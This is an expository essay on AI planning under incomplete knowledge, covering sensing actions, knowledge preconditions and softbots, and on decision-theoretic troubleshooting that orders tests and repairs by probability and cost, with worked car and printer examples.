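A program with rules from causes to effects can predict what an action will do. A planner chains these predictions to search for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal. STRIPS, an influential planner from 1971, described each action with three lists: facts that must hold beforehand, facts that may stop being true, and facts that become true. For example, a robot must be where a box is to push it, and afterwards both are somewhere else.

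Moore (1980), in *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, pointed out that almost all planners were designed as if they had complete information about everything relevant to their situation. Often they treated any statement they could not derive as false. In such a planner, an observation adds no facts to the state and deletes none, so any plan that includes one works just as well without it.

Son and Baral (2001), in *Formalizing sensing actions*, use a high-security door to show what changes when the planner knows less. An agent wants to open the door but does not know whether it is locked. Pushing opens the door if it is unlocked and jams it for good if it is locked. Flipping the lock unlocks a locked door and locks an unlocked one. If the agent pushes right away, it jams the door if the door was locked, and if it flips the lock first, it jams the door if the door was unlocked. Two flips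 cancel out, so adding more flips before the push does not remove the risk.

The plan "if the door is unlocked, push; otherwise flip the lock and push" covers both cases, but the agent cannot carry it out until it checks the lock to learn which branch to take. Checking does not change the door, but no plan is certain to work without it.

### Knowing enough to act

Moore (1985), in *A Formal Theory of Knowledge and Action*, argues that an agent with incomplete knowledge must also consider whether it knows enough to carry out a plan and what it could do to learn the rest.

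Moore's 1980 report illustrates the first with a safe. Most people are physically able to dial the combination, but someone who does not know it cannot open the safe that way. A designer could give every action its own knowledge precondition, such as "knows the combination" for dialing and "knows the number" for telephoning. Moore preferred a single principle, that an agent has to know which action it is in order to use it. "Dial the combination of this safe" describes a particular series of turns, but someone without the combination does not know which series. If the combination is written on a piece of paper, a planner should be able to work out that the agent can read the paper and then dial.

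Litmus paper illustrates the second. Its color shows whether a solution is acid or alkaline. A designer could add "the agent knows whether the solution is acid" to the effects of dipping the paper, but would then be deciding in advance which actions are tests and what they test for. Moore wanted the planner to derive this from a description of how litmus behaves. To learn the acidity, the agent has to know how the color depends on it, that the paper has just been in the solution, and what color the paper is now. Someone who just sees litmus paper on a table learns its color but nothing about any solution.

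Inferring the acidity from the color is a small diagnosis, since the acidity causes the color. Moore's agent makes this inference with the same description it would use to predict the paper's color in a known acid. A planner with a causal description of its actions can therefore work out for itself which of them would be useful tests.

### Knowledge as a relation between situations

Moore described what an agent knows in terms of the situations it considers possible. The agent knows that a door is open if the door is open in all of those situations. Scherl and Levesque added this idea to the situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about actions, in *The Frame Problem And Knowledge-Producing Actions* (1993). They returned to the subject in *Knowledge, action, and the frame problem* (2003).

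The frame problem is the difficulty of stating what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unaffected fact. Raymond Reiter had proposed giving each changeable fact a single axiom that covers all the ways an action can make it true or false. Whatever the axiom does not mention persists. Scherl and Levesque wrote an axiom of this kind for knowledge itself. In Son and Baral's version, it has one part for physical actions and another for sensing actions:

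```
Physical action a:
K(s″, do(a, s))        ≡  ∃s′ [ K(s′, s)  ∧  s″ = do(a, s′) ]

Action that senses whether f is true:
K(s″, do(sense_f, s))  ≡  ∃s′ [ K(s′, s)  ∧  s″ = do(sense_f, s′)  ∧  (f(s′) ≡ f(s)) ]
```

The symbols have the following meanings:

- s, s′ and s″ are situations. A situation is a starting point together with the actions performed since.
- do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. The notation has nothing to do with Pearl's do(x).
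- K(s′, s) means that an agent in situation s considers s′ possible.
- f(s) means that the fact f is true in situation s, and sense_f is the action of finding out whether f is true.
- ≡ means "exactly when", ∃s′ means "there is a situation s′ such that", and ∧ means "and".

After a physical action, the agent considers possible every situation the action would have produced from those it considered possible before. After a sensing action, it does the same but keeps only the situations that agree with the real one about f.

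Thielscher's *Representing the Knowledge of a Robot* describes a robot that can sense whether a door is open and can press a button beside it. The button opens a closed door and closes an open one. If the door is closed but the robot does not know this, it considers two situations possible. In situation A, the real one, the door is closed, and in situation B it is open.

| Action | Real door | What the robot considers possible | What it knows |
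|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Closed | A: closed; B: open | Nothing about the door |
| Sense the door | Closed | A: closed | The door is closed |
| Press the button | Open | A: open | The door is open |

When the robot senses the door, the axiom leaves only the possible situations that match the real one on whether the door is open. The door is closed, so the robot keeps A, which is the real situation, and discards B, where the door is open. Pressing the button then opens the door in the one remaining situation.

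If the robot had pressed the button first, the real door would still have opened. But the door would have closed in B, so the robot still wouldn't have known whether the door was open. It might have pressed the button again even though it had already reached its goal.

According to Son and Baral, Scherl and Levesque proved that sensing actions affect only the agent's knowledge. The result holds largely because their axioms for physical facts do not list sensing actions among the things that change those facts. Thielscher proved the same for his own formalism in one sentence, since he defines pure sensing as an action that leaves the state unchanged. These theorems guarantee that the program will never conclude that using a dipstick puts fuel in a tank, but they are not evidence that real sensors leave the world unchanged.

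Thielscher also describes two robots that cannot get through a closed door. Blindie cannot sense the door, so it never knows whether to press the button that operates it. Dumbie sees that the door is closed but does not know what the button does. Scherl and Levesque's axiom cannot represent Dumbie because it gives actions the same effects in the imagined situations as in the real one, so every robot automatically understands its own actions. Thielscher therefore gives each action two axioms, one for what it does and one for what the robot believes it does. A robot needs both to sense the door and to know what the button causes.

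### Revising a belief and updating it

The two parts of the axiom treat new information differently, which can change the conclusion. In *A Knowledge-Based Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information and Sensing*, Petrick and Bacchus (2002) give the example of an agent that knows exactly one of two infections is present. If the agent observes the second infection, it can conclude that the first is absent. It cannot conclude this if an action causes the second infection, because the first may already have been present.

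Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon drew the general distinction between revision and update in 1991. Revision changes beliefs about a world that has stayed the same, while update changes them because the world has changed. In the example, both operations add the same statement, that the second infection is present.

| Possible beforehand | Revision, after observing the second infection | Update, after causing the second infection |
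|---|---|---|
| Only the first infection | Ruled out | Becomes both infections |
| Only the second infection | Kept | Stays as it was |
| Conclusion about the first infection | Absent | Unknown |

If the two infections were equally likely at first, the probability of the first infection falls to 0 after the observation and stays at 0.5 after the action. This is again the difference between conditioning and intervening, which here can be stated without probabilities. As with the wet lawn, the program has to record how the statement came to be true.

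The sensing part of Scherl and Levesque's axiom works like revision, and the physical part like update. The sensing part covers only the easy case of revision, which *Reasoning about Discrete and Continuous Noisy Sensors and Effectors in Dynamical Systems* (2018) calls knowledge expansion. The agent's knowledge is incomplete but never wrong, so an observation only removes possibilities. If the agent could be mistaken, an observation might contradict every situation the agent considers possible, and the agent would then have to decide which beliefs to give up.

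### Finding a file without renaming one

In the early 1990s, Oren Etzioni and his colleagues at the University of Washington were building "softbots", software agents that used Unix commands where a robot would use arms and cameras. A softbot has little information about the computer it works on and can get more by running commands. In 1992 the group published UWL, a language for describing an agent's actions. It labels each effect as "cause" if it changes the world and "observe" if it only provides information about it. Counting the words in a file has an "observe" effect, while compressing the file has a "cause" effect.

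Goals need labels too. Keith Golden and Daniel Weld extended UWL into a language called SADL, in which "satisfy" means making something true by whatever means and knowing that it is true. Suppose a user asks a softbot to find the file named paper.tex, and the softbot treats this as a goal to satisfy "some file is named paper.tex". It can search the directories, or it can take any file it already knows about and rename it paper.tex. Renaming is quicker and achieves the goal exactly as stated. (If the real paper.tex is in the same directory, a careless renaming may also overwrite it.)

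The user wanted to learn which file was named paper.tex, but the softbot gave a file that name instead. It correctly predicted what renaming would do, and afterwards it correctly believed that the file was named paper.tex. Unlike the driver who pushed the needle of the fuel gauge, it did not confuse a cause with its effect.

The annotation "hands-off" forbids the softbot to change a given fact while it pursues the goal. With "hands-off" on file names, no plan may include renaming files, so the softbot has to search.

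This is stricter than some users need. Someone might want the softbot to find the file currently named paper.tex and rename it kr.tex, which is impossible if it may not change names at all. Golden's *Leap Before You Look* describes another SADL annotation, "initially", for such cases. A goal marked "initially" refers to the time of the user's request, so renaming a file cannot achieve it and could hide the answer. Once the softbot has found the file, it can rename it.

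| Goal | Can rename another file to paper.tex? | Can rename the file it finds? |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfy "some file is named paper.tex" | Yes | Yes |
| The same, with "hands-off" on file names | No | No |
| Find the file that was initially named paper.tex, then satisfy "it is named kr.tex" | Not as a way of finding it | Yes |

A planner may make some of an action's preconditions true, but for others it must find out a fact without changing it. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a planner called XII, whose entry for the command that lists a directory includes both kinds of precondition. The directory must be readable, and XII may make it readable if it is not. XII must also find out the directory's path name, and changing the name would not satisfy this precondition.

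### Knowing when to stop looking

A planner that can look for information also needs a way to tell when it has looked enough. XII could not treat every fact it had not stored as false, because most of those facts were unknown. It also could not store every false fact, because an agent that has listed a directory knows that infinitely many possible file names are not in it.

XII solved this by recording where its information was complete. When it lists a directory, it stores the file names along with a note that the list is complete. If a later goal is to find out whether the directory contains some other file, XII searches its stored facts, finds no such file, and uses the note to answer "no". Without the note, it would have to answer "unknown".

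Observing can only add to these notes, but changing the world can add or remove them. If XII deletes every file in a directory, it has complete information about the directory's contents, even if it didn't before. If it compresses a file, it no longer has that file's length, so its information about the lengths of the files in the directory is no longer complete. Moving in a file of unknown length has the same effect, but moving a file out leaves the information complete.

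The notes keep the planner from searching for the same information twice. Golden and colleagues give the example of a planner looking for an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for under $80. If the airline has no such fare, the planner has no reason to ask the travel agents who sell its tickets. A planner that does not know the airline's answer was complete will ask them all, and may telephone the same one several times because it appears in several directories.

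To measure the savings, the group ran the softbot on two sets of Unix problems, once with the notes and once without. A typical problem was to find a file of more than 5,000 words containing the word "theorem". The softbot started each set with no information about the files, but kept what it gathered from one problem to the next. The group limited each problem to 100 seconds of computing time.

| Problem set | Notes on complete knowledge | Plans examined | Steps executed | Total time (seconds) | Problems unfinished |
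|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 problems, 13 of them solvable | With | 420 | 55 | 109 | 0 |
| | Without | 3,707 | 724 | 966 | 8 |
| 14 problems, all solvable | With | 373 | 55 | 94 | 0 |
| | Without | 1,002 | 140 | 160 | 1 |

In a typical file search without the notes, the softbot listed directories 16 times more than it needed to and asked for the current directory 6 times too often. With the notes, it made no redundant checks. Keeping them added less than 15% to the computation needed to examine each plan.

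Much of the gain came from problems with no solution, where the softbot with notes could stop quickly while the other kept searching. Eight unfinished problems at 100 seconds each account for about 800 of the 966 seconds in the second row. On the set where every problem was solvable, the notes reduced the time by about 40%. Both versions distinguished "cause" from "observe", so the experiment measures the benefit of keeping notes on how much the softbot knows. It did not test a planner without that distinction.

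### Acting first and checking afterwards

XII's successor, PUCCINI, dropped Moore's requirement that an agent know before it acts that the action will achieve the intended result. Golden argues that this requirement rules out sensible behavior. If an agent must know the combination before opening a safe, it cannot find out whether the combination is 31-24-15 by trying it. Nor can it try every combination until one works, although the physicist Richard Feynman estimated that he could open a safe this way in four hours.

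PUCCINI can assume that a condition holds, act on the assumption and check it later. For instance, it may have to identify the user with the login name "map" on a computer where it knows of no users. The Unix command finger reports only users whose first name, last name or login name matches a given word. PUCCINI cannot know beforehand that anyone matches "map", so it runs finger on the assumption that someone does, and the output shows whether such a user exists.

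A check made after the action has to be an observation. Suppose PUCCINI compresses everything in a directory in order to compress one particular file, and afterwards needs to find out whether the file was there. Before acting, it could have either looked for the file or moved it into the directory. Moving the file there now would make "the file is in the directory" true, but too late for the file to be compressed. PUCCINI can only look, and that works only if nothing has moved the file in or out since the compression. According to Golden, the freedom to check later did not make the planner slower.

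### Planning over what is known

Planners that keep track of every possible situation soon have too many to track. Son and Baral count the combinations of a real state and a set of states the agent considers possible. With n facts that can each be true or false, there are 2ⁿ states and 2 to the power (2ⁿ + n) combinations. Five facts give 32 states and about 137 billion combinations. They also propose approximations with only 3ⁿ states, or 243 for five facts, because each fact is known to be true, known to be false or unknown.

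Petrick and Bacchus took a related approach in their planner PKS (Planning with Knowledge and Sensing), which describes actions by how they change what the agent knows. PKS keeps four lists: facts the agent knows, facts whose truth it will know by that point in the plan, quantities whose value it will know, and groups of statements of which exactly one is true. A sensing action adds to the second or third list. The result of an inspection is not available during planning, but the agent will have it when carrying out the plan, so PKS can plan a branch for each outcome. It allows branches only on facts in the second list, so the agent always knows which branch to take.

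In a test problem called "bomb in the toilet", one of several packages contains a bomb, and dunking that package in a toilet disarms it. Each dunking clogs the toilet, which then has to be flushed. The planner is not told which toilets are clogged at the start, so 60 toilets give more than 2⁶⁰ possible starting situations. PKS can ignore these possibilities because it treats a toilet as clear only after flushing it, and flushing works whichever toilets were clogged. It found a plan for 100 packages and 60 toilets in under 12 seconds.

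In the second problem, a patient has at most one of several infections and the wrong medicine is fatal, so the agent has to stain a sample and choose the treatment based on the result. PKS took about 20 seconds to plan for 100 infections. Petrick and Bacchus describe both problems as almost trivial once a planner considers only what it knows. They compare PKS favorably with earlier planners, but the results available for its closest rival covered much smaller problems.

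The shortcut loses some information. If an agent drops a box without knowing whether it is fragile, the box may or may not be broken. A planner that tracks possible situations records that the box is broken if and only if it was fragile, but none of the four lists can store this link. PKS can therefore inspect the box, find it broken and still not infer that it was fragile.

To fill the gap, Petrick and Bacchus write a separate rule: if an object was dropped and is broken, it was fragile. The rule runs from effect to cause, like the rules in MYCIN. It is safe in their example because the agent only drops unbroken things and nothing else can break them. If a designer later gave the agent a hammer, the agent could drop a sturdy box, smash it with the hammer and conclude that the box had been fragile. A planner that applied a causal description to each possible situation would avoid this mistake,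 but it would have to keep track of many more situations.

### Actions that do both

*Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) notes that Scherl and Levesque require every action to affect either the world or the agent's knowledge, but not both. Many real actions affect both. Dialing a combination turns the lock and shows whether the safe opens. Putting litmus paper into a solution and watching it change color is another example.

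Herzig, Lang and Marquis, in *Action representation and partially observable planning using epistemic logic*, reply that a mixed action can always be split into a physical action followed by a sensing action. They divide a coin toss into a blind toss and a look. If the agent knows that the coin starts out showing heads, it loses that knowledge after the blind toss, because the coin could now show heads or tails. It then learns which by looking.

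The order matters, since looking before the toss would reveal nothing about how the coin will land. But some actions reveal how things were before the action changed them. Striking a match, for example, shows that it was good and uses it up. Such an action can still be split into a physical part and a sensing part if the physical part leaves a trace to sense. A good match produces a flame, which the agent sees. The designer has to include the flame in the model even if the agent has no other interest in it.

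Splitting an action also gives the planner two actions where the agent has one. Suppose an agent fills a tank until the pump cuts out, and so learns how much fuel was missing. If the model splits this into a pumping action and a reading action, the planner might choose the reading and skip the pumping. So the designer has to make sure the two parts always occur together.

*FLUX*, which describes a programming method for reasoning agents, treats each such action as a single step. Its cleaning robot has an action "Go", which moves it forward and senses whether there is light in the new place. One axiom covers both effects. It first updates the robot's position in each possible state, then removes the states in which the light at the new place differs from that in the real state. Tossing blind and then looking gives the same result in the same order, but here the planner cannot separate the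 movement from the sensing. Probabilistic planners usually do something similar, attaching a possible observation to every action.

This weakens one version of the argument from planning, because an agent does not have to sort its actions into those that change the world and those that give knowledge. UWL had already put its labels on effects, so one action could have both "cause" and "observe" effects. The agent still has to distinguish the two kinds of effect, because it computes "cause" effects by changing every possible state and "observe" effects by ruling some states out.

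### Finding the fault and removing it

The plan for the bomb disarms every package without revealing which one contained the bomb. The plan for the infections has to identify the disease, because treating the patient for everything would be fatal. In 2014 Jorge Baier, Brent Mombourquette and Sheila McIlraith treated both diagnosis and repair as planning problems, with finding a fault as a knowledge goal and removing it as a goal to change the world. They also showed that some problems with knowledge goals can be translated into ordinary planning problems that existing planners can solve.

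An agent can achieve either goal without the other. Suppose a lamp does not light, and the agent knows that either the bulb or the fuse has failed, but not both.

| Plan | Does the lamp work? | Does the agent know which part failed? |
|---|---|---|
| Replace both parts and throw the old ones away | Yes | No |
| Try the bulb in another lamp | No | Yes |
| Try the bulb in another lamp, then replace the faulty part | Yes | Yes |

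The knowledge goal must be stated as carefully as the goal in the search for paper.tex. If the goal is only to know whether the lamp's bulb is good, the agent can achieve it by fitting a new bulb that it knows to be good. To diagnose the fault, the agent needs a goal that refers to the bulb that was in the lamp when it failed. Someone who just wants to read may be satisfied with the first plan in the table, but a manufacturer investigating why its lamps keep failing needs to know which part was at fault.

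## Choosing repairs and tests by their effects, 1993–2001

In the early 1990s, a group at Microsoft Research designed troubleshooting programs for people who want a device to work again and may not care which part failed. Earlier diagnostic programs, such as the General Diagnostic Engine, concentrated on identifying the fault. Heckerman and colleagues designed their program to get the device working at the lowest expected cost, counting the price of every test and repair.

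This changes which tests are worth making. A test that distinguishes between two faults has no value if the same repair fixes both, and an accurate test can cost more than the wasted repairs it prevents. Planning also becomes harder, because the program has to compare every way of combining tests and repairs. For a device with five components and three possible observations, the tree of possible plans has nearly 340,000 endpoints. The group therefore started with a simple case that could be solved exactly and extended the solution by approximation.

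### Which component to inspect first

In the simple case, exactly one component is faulty. An inspection always shows whether a component works, and the mechanic repairs a faulty one on the spot. The cost of inspecting or repairing a component does not depend on what the mechanic did before. Suppose a car will not start and there are three suspects, with these invented figures:

| Component | Probability of fault | Inspection | Repair | Probability ÷ inspection cost |
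|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0.3 | $10 | $100 | 0.030 |
| Spark plugs | 0.2 | $10 | $40 | 0.020 |
| Starter | 0.5 | $50 | $200 | 0.010 |

The expected cost of repair is the average total cost of working through the list until the car starts. The mechanic pays to inspect a component only if the fault was not in an earlier one, and pays to repair it only if it is faulty. In the order of the table, the sum is:

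```
Battery        1.0 × $10  +  0.3 × $100  =   $40
Spark plugs    0.7 × $10  +  0.2 × $40   =   $15
Starter        0.5 × $50  +  0.5 × $200  =  $125
                                  Total     $180
```

Checking the starter first, then the battery and the plugs, costs $195. The starter is the most likely part to be faulty, but half the time the mechanic would spend $50 to learn that it is fine.

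To find the best order in general, Breese and Heckerman (2013), in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, a paper first presented in 1996, swap two neighboring steps. Call the two components A and B, their fault probabilities p_A and p_B, and their inspection costs C_A and C_B. Let q be the probability that the mechanic gets as far as this pair without finding the fault. The two inspections then cost, on average:

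```
A before B:    q × C_A  +  (q − p_A) × C_B
B before A:    q × C_B  +  (q − p_B) × C_A
```

The swap changes nothing before or after the pair. It also leaves the average repair bill the same, because the car has one fault, which costs the same to repair whenever the mechanic finds it. Subtracting the first line from the second leaves p_A × C_B − p_B × C_A, so inspecting A first is cheaper exactly when p_A/C_A is greater than p_B/C_B. Any sequence not in descending order of this ratio contains a neighboring pair in the wrong order, and swapping that pair lowers the cost. So the cheapest sequence runs from the highest ratio to the lowest.

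The rule is older than these programs. Lín (2013), in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (a later paper with the same main title), traces it to Wayne Smith in 1956 and Richard Bellman in 1957. The rule also covers parts that nobody can usefully inspect. For example, a user can reinstall a printer driver but can hardly tell by looking whether the file is corrupt, so the program counts the cost of reinstalling as the inspection cost and sets the repair cost to zero.

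The formula includes the cost of one inspection that a confident mechanic would skip. If the battery and the plugs are fine, the starter must be at fault, and not inspecting it would save $25 on average. If the last inspection were always skipped, the best plan with only two suspects would be to inspect the cheaper one, whatever the probabilities. But the inspection protects against replacing a good starter when the single-fault assumption is wrong. For devices that may have several faults, Heckerman and colleagues recalculate the probabilities after each step and still use a ratio of probability to cost, as an approximation.

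### What a test is worth

The mechanic could also switch on the headlights before inspecting anything. Suppose they stay dark if the battery is dead and shine otherwise.

- With probability 0.3 they stay dark. The mechanic inspects and replaces the battery, for $110.
- With probability 0.7 they shine. The mechanic inspects the plugs and then, if necessary, the starter. The expected cost from here is $200.

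The average cost with the test is 0.3 × $110 + 0.7 × $200 = $173, compared with $180 without it. All of the saving comes from not inspecting good batteries, and the test is worth making if it costs less than $7.

A program can do this calculation for every available test, but an exact answer would also require it to consider the tests that might follow each one. Heckerman and colleagues avoid this by assuming that at most one more test is possible, followed only by inspections and repairs. The program takes the first step of whichever plan looks cheapest, updates its probabilities and calculates again.

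This shortcut compares making a test now with never making it, so it leaves out the option of trying a promising repair first and testing only if the repair fails. Langseth and Jensen (2003), in *Decision theoretic troubleshooting of coherent systems*, measured the effect of this omission on nine models of printer problems small enough for a computer to find the best plan. Plans that asked the user no questions cost on average 59% more than the best plan. Choosing questions by this now-or-never rule reduced the excess to 21.5%, and adding the option of asking after the next repair reduced it to 2.5%. In two of the nine models, the now-or-never rule produced costlier plans than asking no questions.

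When a car will not start, the headlights are worth checking but not worth replacing. The ordering rule alone does not capture this difference. In the example, dark headlights are as probable as a dead battery. If new bulbs cost $5, a program that ranked every item by its association with the breakdown would give the bulbs a ratio of 0.3/5 = 0.06 and replace them first.

The group's program avoids this mistake because the probability in its ratio is the probability that the device will work after the repair. If there is one fault and repairs always succeed, this equals the probability that the component is faulty, so an ordinary diagnosis can guide the choice of repair. But the two are equal only for components whose failure stops the device. The designers therefore specify which variables are causes before the program calculates any ratio. Repairable variables must lie upstream of the trouble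 in the causal graph, and the lights and the fuel gauge are on a separate list of things to observe and never repair.

### The gauge after the tank is full

After a repair, the program must compute new probabilities, although some of its evidence dates from before the repair. In the fuel gauge example from the first section, suppose the gauge read empty and the driver has since filled the tank. The program must now compute the probability that the gauge will read not-empty.

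A single network has one variable for the tank and one for the gauge reading. If the program enters the new fact that the tank has fuel but keeps the old fact that the gauge reads empty, only a gauge stuck on empty fits both, and the probability of a not-empty reading comes out as 0. The program has wrongly treated facts from different times as true at the same time.

It could instead delete the old reading, since filling the tank may have changed it. The answer is then 0.95, the probability that a gauge nobody has looked at reads not empty when the car has fuel. That is too high, because the empty reading was some evidence that the gauge was stuck, and filling the tank does not remove that evidence.

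The correct calculation uses the old reading to revise the probabilities for the gauge and then predicts the new reading from those.

| Condition of the gauge | Probability before looking | Probability after it read empty | Reading once the tank is full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.90 | 0.783 | Not-empty |
| Stuck on empty | 0.05 | 0.217 | Empty |
| Stuck on not-empty | 0.05 | 0 | Not-empty |

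The answer is 0.783. Heckerman and colleagues get it in one calculation by drawing the tank and the reading twice but the condition of the gauge only once.

```
Before filling:    tank = unknown  →  reading = empty

↑
                                 condition of the gauge

↓
After filling:     tank = fuel     →  reading = ?
```

They build such a network for any device and any action as follows:

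1. Decide which variables the action can affect. Filling the tank can change the tank and the reading, but not the condition of the gauge.
2. For each variable that the action can affect through its causes, add a variable for the mechanism. Its values are all the ways in which the causes could determine the effect, such as a working gauge or a stuck one.
3. Assign probabilities to the mechanisms and to everything else that the action cannot affect.
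4. Copy each affected variable, so that it appears once before the action and once after. Both copies use the same mechanism.
5. In the "after" half, cut the arrows into whatever the action sets, and set it.
6. Enter the old observations in the "before" half and read the predictions from the "after" half.

Breese and Heckerman call this a persistence network. Its two halves share one mechanism, on the assumption that the action doesn't change that mechanism. The planners in the previous section assumed that facts persist unless an action changes them, and here the links between causes and effects persist too. The assumption can be false, since a mechanic who fills the tank and also thumps the dashboard may free a stuck needle.

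The network can become very large. If a device works or fails depending on five components that each work or fail, it has 2³² possible mechanisms, or about 4.3 billion. The group usually assumes that each faulty component has its own independent chance of stopping the device. Each component then needs only its own small mechanism, whose probabilities the program can take from the original network.

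### Causal arrows, and what they leave open

The network gives the right answer only if its arrows run from causes to effects. Suppose a designer starts from the network in which the arrow runs from the reading to the tank, which fits the same observations. Filling the tank then cuts the arrow into the tank. No arrow leads from the tank to the reading, so the reading persists, and the model predicts with certainty that the gauge of a full tank will still read empty. Heckerman and colleagues state the requirement explicitly: the original network has to reflect causal interaction, and probabilistic dependence is not enough. (In related work, Heckerman and Ross Shachter defined causes in terms of what a decision can affect.)

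Causal arrows are necessary here but not sufficient. Heckerman and colleagues point out that the original network limits the probabilities of the mechanisms without always determining them. Their gauge can also be backwards, which the example has left out so far. Consider two collections of cars:

| Condition of the gauge | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.90 | 0.95 |
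| Stuck on empty | 0.05 | 0 |
| Stuck on not-empty | 0.05 | 0 |
| Backwards | 0 | 0.05 |
| Correct reading, whatever the tank holds | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Not-empty reading after an empty reading and a fill | 0.783 | 0.826 |

In both collections, 95% of full tanks and 95% of empty tanks give the correct reading. Someone could not tell the collections apart by recording tanks and readings, or by filling tanks at random and then looking at the gauges. The collections differ only in what to expect from a particular car that has already shown one reading. A repair program always works on a particular car, so it needs to know how gauges fail as well as how often they are wrong.

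*Anytime Near-Optimal Troubleshooting Applied to an Auxiliary Truck Braking System* (Warnquist, Pernestål and Nyberg, 2009) addresses a further difficulty, caused by time. In its model of a truck's hydraulic brake, an arrow leads from the oil to the gasket because bad oil can ruin a gasket. If a mechanic changes the oil and the program only cuts the arrows into "oil" and sets it to "good", the model predicts that the gasket has probably recovered. But fresh oil cannot undo damage done on the road. The arrow is causal, but it describes what happens during driving rather than during a repair. The program therefore also removes the arrows between a repaired component and other components.

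For routine use, Heckerman and colleagues avoid the double network. After a repair, their program deletes every old observation of anything downstream of the repaired part, as in the calculation that gave 0.95. This discards some evidence, but the group found the results good enough, partly because two components rarely fail around the same time. The shortcut still requires causal arrows to identify which observations are downstream of the repair.

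### Changing a setting in order to learn

When a document does not come out of a network printer, an experienced user may try a printer attached directly to the computer. This is more than an observation, because the user changes a setting, but it does not repair the network printer. Breese and Heckerman added this kind of action to their planner, which changes a setting, observes the result, restores the setting and then plans its repairs.

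The program needs the double network here because printing failed with the old setting and may succeed with the new one, and a single network cannot record both results. If the program deleted the first result, it would lose its evidence that anything was wrong. The components appear only once in the double network, because changing a setting neither breaks nor repairs them.

In the printing example, the program compares three ways to begin:

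| First step | Expected time to repair |
|---|---|
| Check that the network printer is on and online, and continue with repairs | 13.62 minutes |
| Ask where the printer is, then repair | 13.71 minutes |
| Try printing locally, then repair | 12.98 minutes |

Local printing works with probability 0.42. That largely rules out a fault in the computer, and the remaining repairs take 7.07 minutes on average. Local printing fails with probability 0.58, which points to the printer driver or another fault in the computer, and the repairs then take 13.83 minutes on average. The weighted average is 10.98 minutes, and changing the setting and changing it back adds 2 minutes. Asking for the printer's location also gives some information, but not enough to justify the time it takes.

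Physicians use the same method. Breese and Heckerman mention one who asks a patient with headaches to change their diet or working habits, to rule out an allergy or stress. Like dialing a combination, changing the diet both alters the world and gives information. The program has to predict how the change will affect the headaches before it can learn anything from the outcome.

### Simulated breakdowns

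To find out how much their method saves, Heckerman and colleagues simulated 1,000 cars that would not start, using a Bayesian network in place of each car. For each case, the program set "engine starts" to abnormal and then drew a state for every component at random, according to its updated probability. A planner requested repairs or observations, and the simulation returned the result of each, until the car started. The program then added up the cost of the repairs and observations.

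Four planners faced the same cases. One knew the fault from the start, which gives a lower limit on the cost. One used the group's method. Another tried components in a fixed order, beginning with those that were cheapest to inspect, and the last made repairs at random.| Planner | Average cost per car |
|---|---|
| Knows the fault | $127 |
| The group's method | $154 |
| Fixed order | $298 |
| Random | $457 |

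The method costs about half as much as the fixed order, and about 21% more than a planner that already knows the fault. Breese and Heckerman report that it also performed well when several faults were present. In a similar simulation of printing problems, they compared planners that could change settings with planners that could not. The first averaged 13.4 minutes and the second 14.4. They do not say how many cases they ran, so it is hard to know how far to trust the one-minute difference, though they note that even a small saving adds up over millions of printing problems a year.

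These results are limited evidence of how well the method would work in the field. The planner used the same network that generated the breakdowns, so its probabilities were correct by construction, whereas a real planner relies on experts' estimates. The fixed-order planner was also a weak baseline, since it did not use the probabilities of the faults and made no extra tests. Some of the $144 saved on each car may come just from knowing which faults are common.

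The simulations also do not test whether a repair program needs causal knowledge. None of the planners confused symptoms with causes. Even the random one chose only among real components, so it could waste money on a working starter but never on headlight bulbs. Testing the need for causal knowledge would require comparison with a planner that had accurate probabilities and could "repair" anything in the network, including the gauge. The experiments instead show the value of weighing probabilities against costs once somebody has supplied the list of causes.

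The method did reach ordinary users. Microsoft delivered a version for printing problems, without the setting changes, in a support kit for Windows 95.

### Repair without diagnosis

A mechanic could object that none of this is necessary, because replacing the whole device gets rid of the fault, whatever it is. Heckerman and colleagues include this option as a "service call", which costs a fixed amount and is certain to leave the user with a working device. In their example, an airplane has engine trouble on the runway, and the mechanic may replace the engine and send the faulty one to the maintenance shop.

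Suppose a garage will collect the car from the earlier example and return it in working order for $150. Calling the garage at once is cheaper than inspecting all three components, which costs $180. Checking the battery and the plugs first, and calling the garage only if both are fine, is cheaper still, with an expected cost of $40 + $15 + 0.5 × $150 = $130.

Checking the plugs, and replacing them if necessary, costs $18 on average and has a 0.2 chance of making a call to the garage unnecessary. This is worthwhile only if the call costs more than $90, because 0.2 times its price must exceed $18. For the battery, the threshold is about $133. If the garage charges less than $90, the driver should call straight away, without finding out what is wrong. The group's general rule is to call as soon as 1 divided by the price of the call exceeds the ratio of success probability to expected cost for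 every remaining repair.

The objection is therefore right that an agent can remove a fault without identifying it. Langseth and Jensen, whose programs help people with broken printers, assume that these users don't care about the cause and want to stop as soon as the printer works. One of their most useful steps is switching the printer off and on again, which fixes many temporary problems without revealing what they were.

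But the driver chooses the service call because of what it will do to the car. A program that called the garage would not need probabilities for the battery or the starter, but it would need to predict that the car will run afterwards. Such predictions can be wrong. Replacing a printer will not help if the fault is in the network cable, and replacing both will not help if the document is corrupt. Choosing to replace "the whole device" requires knowing where the device ends and that the fault is inside it. This is coarse causal knowledge, but it may be enough when replacement is cheap enough.

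### When the ordering rule fails

The ordering rule is exact only under its strict assumptions. Lín examined what happens when a single assumption fails. His results concern the worst case and hold unless P = NP, which would mean that a large class of problems most computer scientists believe to be hard all have fast solutions.

| Change to the simple case | What no fast algorithm can guarantee |
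|---|---|
| One action can cure several faults, and several actions can cure the same fault | A cost below four times the minimum |
| Several faults can occur together and are not independent | A cost below four times the minimum |
| Actions share preparatory work, such as opening the casing, and there may be several ways to reach a part | A cost below four times the minimum |
| The program can ask questions or make extra tests | A cost within any fixed multiple of the minimum |

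A small example from Langseth and Jensen shows how the rule can fail when repairs overlap. Every action costs 1 and always repairs its component. Under the rule, the program starts with the action most likely to fix the device, at 62%, but it may then need both of the other actions. This order costs 1.53 on average, even if the program recalculates the probabilities after each failure. Starting with an action that has a 53% chance costs 1.47, because a single further action then covers everything that could still be wrong.

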